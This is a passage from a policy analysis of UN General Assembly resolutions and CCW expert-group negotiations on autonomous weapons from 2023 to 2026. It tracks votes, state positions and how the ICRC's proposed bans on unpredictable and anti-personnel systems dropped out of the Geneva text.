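These totals are well below those for the resolutions as a whole, but fewer states vote on individual paragraphs, so it is better to compare them with other paragraphs of the same text. In the full Assembly, the best-supported paragraph put to a separate vote received 152 votes in 2024 and 150 in 2025. The reference to two tiers therefore lost the sponsors 14 votes in 2024 and 10 in 2025, even though it only noted what Guterres had said.

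The paragraph calling on CCW parties to work towards completing the Geneva elements "with a view to future negotiations" did slightly worse in 2025, passing in the full Assembly by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions. The paragraph thanking the ICRC and other contributors passed by 146 votes to none, with 8 abstentions.

In 2025, nobody requested a separate vote on the paragraph about weapons that cannot comply with the law or on the one about the role of humans. Russia had announced that it would oppose or abstain on eleven other paragraphs. The two paragraphs closest to the substance of the ICRC's position were among the least contested, probably because they contained little new for governments to accept.

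### Why a yes vote does not endorse the ICRC's bans

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can make recommendations to its members but cannot legislate for them, and its decisions are binding mainly on internal matters such as the UN budget. Computer Weekly (2023) described UN resolutions as formal expressions of opinion or will, of which only the Security Council's are binding. A state therefore takes on no new legal duty by voting for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and it remains bound by existing humanitarian law however it votes.

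A resolution can still be evidence of what states believe the law to be. The International Court of Justice accepted this in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but said that a resolution's value as evidence depends on its content and the conditions in which the Assembly adopted it. The resolutions on autonomous weapons may strengthen the existing rule they restate, but they cannot be evidence of an emerging ban on unpredictable or anti-personnel systems because they contain no such ban.

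Governments' explanations of their votes also show that some supported a resolution without endorsing the ICRC's call for new law. In 2023 the American delegate said that the United States was "pleased to support" the first resolution but that the time was not right to begin negotiating a binding instrument, according to the official record in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023). She called the draft articles that her government and six partners had submitted in Geneva the best way to make progress. The articles would clarify how existing law applies, which the United States considered necessary before anyone could responsibly negotiate a treaty. It also opposed any parallel process outside the CCW. Its vote was therefore only for a report and further discussion.

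Britain took a similar position in 2025 on behalf of 15 states, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), the group welcomed the call to finish the work in Geneva but insisted that any negotiations take place within the CCW and not prejudge the nature of their outcome. These states think "future negotiations" could end in a political declaration, while Austria and others that want a treaty see the phrase as a step towards binding law.

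### Russia's objections and the American change of vote

Russia has opposed all three resolutions. In 2023 it said the draft was intended to move the subject from Geneva to the UN and undermine the Group of Governmental Experts, which it considers the only suitable forum. It argued that the Group includes the key states and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. The Group's consensus rule also gives Russia a veto it lacks in the Assembly.

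Russia's concern had some basis, because the first resolution named the Group as the main place for the work but the second set up talks in New York. The 2025 text largely addressed that concern. Its sponsors ordered no further consultations in New York, directed their main request to the CCW's parties, and urged more states to join the convention.

Russia then objected to the reference to future negotiations, which it saw as an attempt to rewrite the Group's mandate and prejudge its results. That mandate is to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The resolution goes further than the mandate by naming negotiations as an aim, but it leaves open whether they should produce a treaty.

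Some of Russia's arguments address the ICRC's reasons for new law more than the resolutions themselves. In 2023 the Russian delegate denied that the principles of humanity and the demands of public conscience could be the sole basis for restricting a type of weapon. In 2025 Russia rejected "subjective" requirements such as ethical ones. The ICRC's case for an anti-personnel ban depends heavily on ethics, so better drafting would not resolve this disagreement of principle. The resolutions list ethics as one perspective among several, which leaves the disagreement open.

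Russia also accused the sponsors of dwelling on the risks. It argued that autonomous weapons can work more efficiently than human operators and make fewer errors. Kevin Jon Heller expects much the same. The sponsors had partly allowed for this view, since the 2023 and 2025 resolutions include a recognition that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances".

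Finally, Russia objected to the participation of groups other than states. In 2023 it announced that it would vote against the paragraph inviting the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry to submit their views. In 2025 it said it was counterproductive for non-governmental organisations to take part on an equal footing with states.

The UN library's record for resolution 80/57 lists Russia among the additional sponsors. This is almost certainly an error, because Russia told the committee that it would vote against the draft as a whole and urged others to do the same. The original draft names 21 sponsors, including Austria, Brazil, Kiribati, Mexico and the Philippines, but not Russia.

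India and Russia voted against the first resolution. Iran said in both 2023 and 2025 that it would abstain. In 2023 it complained that the draft referred to human rights and to a conference that had excluded some states.

The United States voted in favour in 2023 and against in 2025. One likely reason is that the 2025 text endorsed future negotiations, which the United States had considered premature even when it voted yes in 2023. The change was also part of a broader pattern. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that both countries opposed resolutions on military uses of AI in November 2025.

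The pattern extended beyond AI. Reaching Critical Will reported that the committee adopted a text on transparency in outer space without a vote in 2024. In 2025, the United States, Israel and Ukraine voted against its successor in the full Assembly, according to a United Nations press release. The American vote on autonomous weapons is therefore weak evidence that the country's view of these weapons in particular had changed. The sponsors of the autonomous weapons resolutions still lost the support of a leading military power that had backed their first text.

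### What the resolutions did in practice

The resolutions had their clearest effects on the UN's own staff and calendar, which the Assembly can direct. The first resolution led to the Secretary-General's 2024 report on governments' views. It also asked him to invite the ICRC's views and print them in an annex, so the ICRC's call for a binding instrument became part of an official UN document. This made the call more visible, though the Assembly did not adopt the views it had collected. The resolution also put autonomous weapons on the following year's agenda, as Stop Killer Robots (2023) emphasised, and the Assembly has returned to the subject in each later session.

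The 2024 resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The campaign's *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) described them as the first talks on the subject to include all states. States outside the CCW can attend its Geneva meetings as observers but have no part in its decisions. In New York they could exchange views on an equal footing with other states, although the consultations had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

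Russia later dismissed the consultations as a limited number of states repeating familiar positions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia had opposed the resolution that created them, so its account is not neutral. The Assembly noted the consultations "with appreciation" in December 2025, in a paragraph that passed by 141 votes to 1, with 15 abstentions. It encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" but did not order a second round.

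The 2025 resolution instead backed the Geneva process. The timing was useful because the Group had two sessions left before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. But the request was modest, since the Assembly asked the parties only to "work towards completing" the draft elements. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 states had already declared in September 2025 that the elements were a sufficient basis for negotiations.

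The First Committee's fourth text received 163 votes in favour in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023. A month later, the CCW's parties agreed to start drafting an instrument over the next two years, as The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

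## How much of the ICRC's position is in the Geneva text?

The text that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted on 4 September 2026 defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does and calls for human control over them, but it contains neither of the two bans the ICRC recommends. Earlier drafts were closer to the ICRC's position, and several of the changes that moved the text away from it came in the last two days of talks.

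The text is not binding, but it matters because the UN General Assembly asked CCW parties in 2025 to work towards completing it, and because it is the natural starting point for the instrument they have since agreed to draft.

The chair of the Group (the GGE on LAWS), the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the first "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it repeatedly over the next two years. Nothing in the version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), was final until states had agreed on everything. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text from June 2026, draft reports from 7 July and 3 September, and the final report. A week after its adoption, states and the ICRC gave a preparatory committee their views of the result, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting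 Parties*.

| ICRC's 2021 recommendation | December 2025 text | July 2026 draft | Final report, as participants described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | Bans use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Keeps this ban and adds requirements of predictability and explainability | Ban and added requirements both gone |
| Ban anti-personnel weapons | No ban | No ban | No ban |
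| Limit targets, for example to military objectives by nature | States should restrict use to "military objects" | Restriction removed | No sign that states restored it |
| Limit duration, area and scale, and keep human supervision | States should take several such measures | Specific measures for human judgement and control | Control and human judgement, with fewer practical measures |

### The definition and human control

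The definition is the ICRC's clearest success. The December text covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention. A system still counts if a person has set its target parameters or uses it only to damage objects.

According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch read out the Group's understanding of the final wording shortly before the adoption. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function, and the Group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. A drone sold for reconnaissance would therefore count if it could also choose and strike targets by itself. The definition is much broader than the one Germany favoured in 2024, which covered only systems that set their own objectives, but Germany joined the consensus.

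One exception appears to be a weapon sent against a specific group that military personnel have already picked out, such as a particular formation. In den Bosch distinguished such a group from a class of targets, within which the weapon selects its target. A munition sent against any tank of a certain type falls within the definition, but one sent against a tank company that a commander has already identified may not, even if the munition selects which vehicle to hit. The ICRC's definition would probably cover both.

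The December text's provisions on human control had adopted much of the ICRC's second tier. States were to limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of strikes. They were also to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This last requirement would have ruled out a weapon that revises its target profile as it encounters new vehicles.

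Other measures in the draft were looser than the ICRC's. The ICRC had suggested using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, whereas the draft recommended a defined perimeter that would make harm to civilians less likely. The ICRC also wanted people to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene, but the draft would have allowed a munition that nobody could recall, as long as it destroyed or disabled itself. All the measures were recommendations, because the list began with "should".

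Paragraph 36 of the July draft still contained specific measures. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warned in August that their level of detail "must not be lost", but the final report left out much of it. Norway told the preparatory committee that the report listed only some of the relevant measures, and Norway and France both said the safeguard on mission parameters was missing. Türkiye had referred to a paragraph on mission parameters on the evening of 4 September, so states probably cut the safeguard in the hours before they adopted the report.

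Italy described the control in the final text as "exercised directly or indirectly". Indirect control could require as little as the "role of humans" in the General Assembly's resolutions, depending on how much of that control an army can exercise before launch. The ICRC welcomed the report's affirmation that people must retain control and judgement in the use of force and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. But it called the lack of specific guidance for those who develop and use the weapons "a missed opportunity".

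### How the ban on unpredictable weapons disappeared

The December text prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". This rule became paragraph 32 of the July draft. It resembles the ICRC's 2021 test but is narrower in most respects. The ICRC's test would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

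Paragraph 32 concerned a weapon's effects, not its inner workings. Suppose a loitering munition recognises tanks with a machine-learning model that its engineers froze before deployment. Trials have shown how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, but nobody can explain why. A commander who sends it over a stretch of desert with no tractors can anticipate and limit what it will hit, which would satisfy paragraph 32. The weapon would fail the ICRC's test, however, because the commander could not explain an error afterwards.

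The threshold in paragraph 32 also came from existing law and depended on the circumstances of each attack, so the same munition might be lawful over the desert and unlawful over a farming village. Under the ICRC's proposal, a design that was too unpredictable would be illegal everywhere. Paragraph 32 covered only use, while the ICRC's draft treaty clauses extend to development, production, stockpiling and transfer. The paragraph was stricter than the 2021 wording in one respect, because the user had to be able to limit the effects as well as foresee them.

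The July draft dealt with explanation separately, in paragraph 39(c), which required the way a weapon operates to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC argued that this provision and paragraph 32 together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. That was a fair reading, although paragraph 39(c) places a requirement on developers and does not ban weapons that fail to meet it.

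The requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability were a recent addition to the rolling text. None of these words appears in the December version, although Brazil later said that all earlier versions had referred to them. Ireland traced them to the text of June 2026.

The terms in paragraph 39 were removed in September. When den Bosch presented his revised draft on 3 September, he acknowledged that some delegations did not see them as agreed terms of humanitarian law, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He kept the paragraph and tried to clarify what the terms meant. A week later, Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Mexico and Norway regretted the loss of wording or guarantees on predictability.

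States also removed or rewrote paragraph 32. They probably did so in the final day and a half, because In den Bosch had not listed it among the main changes on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC said that the ban on unpredictable weapons had found broad support but "was not retained in the final text". Brazil complained that the report failed to recognise even the existing prohibition of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit.

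The omission does not make such weapons lawful, since customary law still forbids indiscriminate ones. But it removes an agreed formula for applying that law to autonomous weapons. According to in den Bosch, under the final report people should be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Of the ICRC's three requirements, understanding therefore remains in some form, as a measure to reduce risk.

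The Geneva text also no longer contains a clause against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In den Bosch deleted it on 3 September because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and because "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

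Switzerland described the 3 September draft as the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil said that further dilution would be "untenable". States diluted it further the next day, but both countries still joined the consensus. Austria blamed a few delegations for introducing fundamental changes at the last minute.

Participants disagreed about whether the final report follows the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it does, while Cuba said it does not. Brazil said the "clear language on prohibitions" had been diluted, which may explain the disagreement.

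### What the ICRC asked states to add

The ICRC wrote its August working paper before these cuts, when its main concern was what the July draft lacked. It proposed two additions, numbered to fit that draft:

- **Paragraph 35 bis** would prohibit the development and use of anti-personnel autonomous weapons.
- **Paragraph 36(b) bis** would restrict the use of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

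The first proposal reuses the wording that Kiribati had put before the Secretary-General in 2024, but it leaves out production, stockpiling and transfer.

The ICRC repeated its earlier warning about violations in battle and gave two reasons for this ban that concern other users and settings. Police and other security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might also acquire them. These arguments support a ban on development, because a rule that covered only use in war would leave the weapons available for other purposes. Governments can also support the ban for these reasons without accepting the ICRC's ethical argument about "death by algorithm", which the paper barely mentions.

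To illustrate the limit on targets, the ICRC described a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers but that is back in purely civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it. A tank or warship is much less likely to change status in this way.

The ICRC said that this limit had appeared in earlier drafts, citing those of May and December 2025. The December draft uses the term "military objects", which is not the usual legal term. It could mean objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC assumes, but a government could also argue that it includes a bus full of soldiers. On either reading, limiting targets to objects would have kept weapons from targeting soldiers directly, much as Pakistan's proposal would. Removing the limit from the July draft therefore also removed some indirect protection for people.

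Despite these gaps, the ICRC called the July draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It thought the draft captured real agreement and that negotiators could add the missing rules later. It also had a practical reason not to insist on those rules first, since an unfinished argument over content would have given states that were not ready to negotiate grounds to ask for more discussion. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including a narrow majority of the CCW's parties (66 of 128).

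The ICRC used the same phrase in September, even though the final report had lost paragraph 32 and the predictability requirements, both of which it had said in August "must be retained". It now counted the Group's three years of work, as well as the report, as part of the basis. Its delegate argued that the Group's mandate was over and said that negotiators should settle both missing bans. This puts starting negotiations ahead of securing their content, which is risky in a forum where any party can block a rule.

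### Why states resisted

States bargained over the most contested paragraphs in informal sessions, so there is little public record of who opposed which clause. Türkiye put a detailed statement on record just before the adoption. The statement mentioned neither of the ICRC's additions, but Türkiye's conditions for joining the consensus ruled out both.

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. Türkiye read every "must" as reflecting a state's existing duties and binding the state only as far as those duties went. It said it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, and it did not accept that the text described settled customary law. It added that "control and human judgment" set no new standard and did not require constant direct control of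 a weapon.

The ICRC says its additions go beyond existing law, so a government that shares Türkiye's view would have to reject them whatever it thought of the bus example. That view also illustrates the ICRC's argument for a treaty, because two armies could accept the same paragraph and still follow different rules.

Türkiye also sought to protect its industry, saying that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and development or require companies to share source code or training data. India likewise told the preparatory committee that a future framework should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technologies.

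Russia repeated its objections to any new restrictions. The United States described some of the gaps as unfinished work, saying the Group had needed more time to agree on how existing law applies to the use of these weapons and on when states should review modified systems. Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. This resembles Cox's objection to the mine ban, and it is the hardest one for the ICRC to answer inside the CCW, where those states also have a veto.

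### The review conference of November 2026

By September the argument had moved from the text to the next mandate. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore circulated a paper setting out the options, and governments told the preparatory committee which they preferred:

- Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico wanted a mandate to negotiate, as did the ICRC, which asked for a new CCW protocol.
- Norway wanted negotiations that aimed for binding law but could also produce practical guidelines.
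- The United States suggested several years of work with more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice.
- Peru, whose ambassador was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, sought a mandate bold enough for real progress and balanced enough for broad support.
- India wanted to continue deliberations and discuss how states were applying the agreed elements at home.
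- Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion.

Panama proposed that if states merely renewed the old mandate, they should cut the Group's meetings to five days at most.

The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that before the Geneva conference opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed launching negotiations. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, said around 100 countries supported legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

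*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left its legal status open.

This goes further than the previous mandate, under which the Group could formulate only the elements of an instrument, but it falls short of what the ICRC had requested. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

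Løvold points out that a later CCW meeting would still have to adopt the result as a binding protocol, which gives opponents another chance to delay. The drafters also have to work by consensus. The ICRC therefore needs every party to accept an anti-personnel ban that no draft since December 2025 has included, and to restore a rule on unpredictable weapons that the drafters dropped in September.
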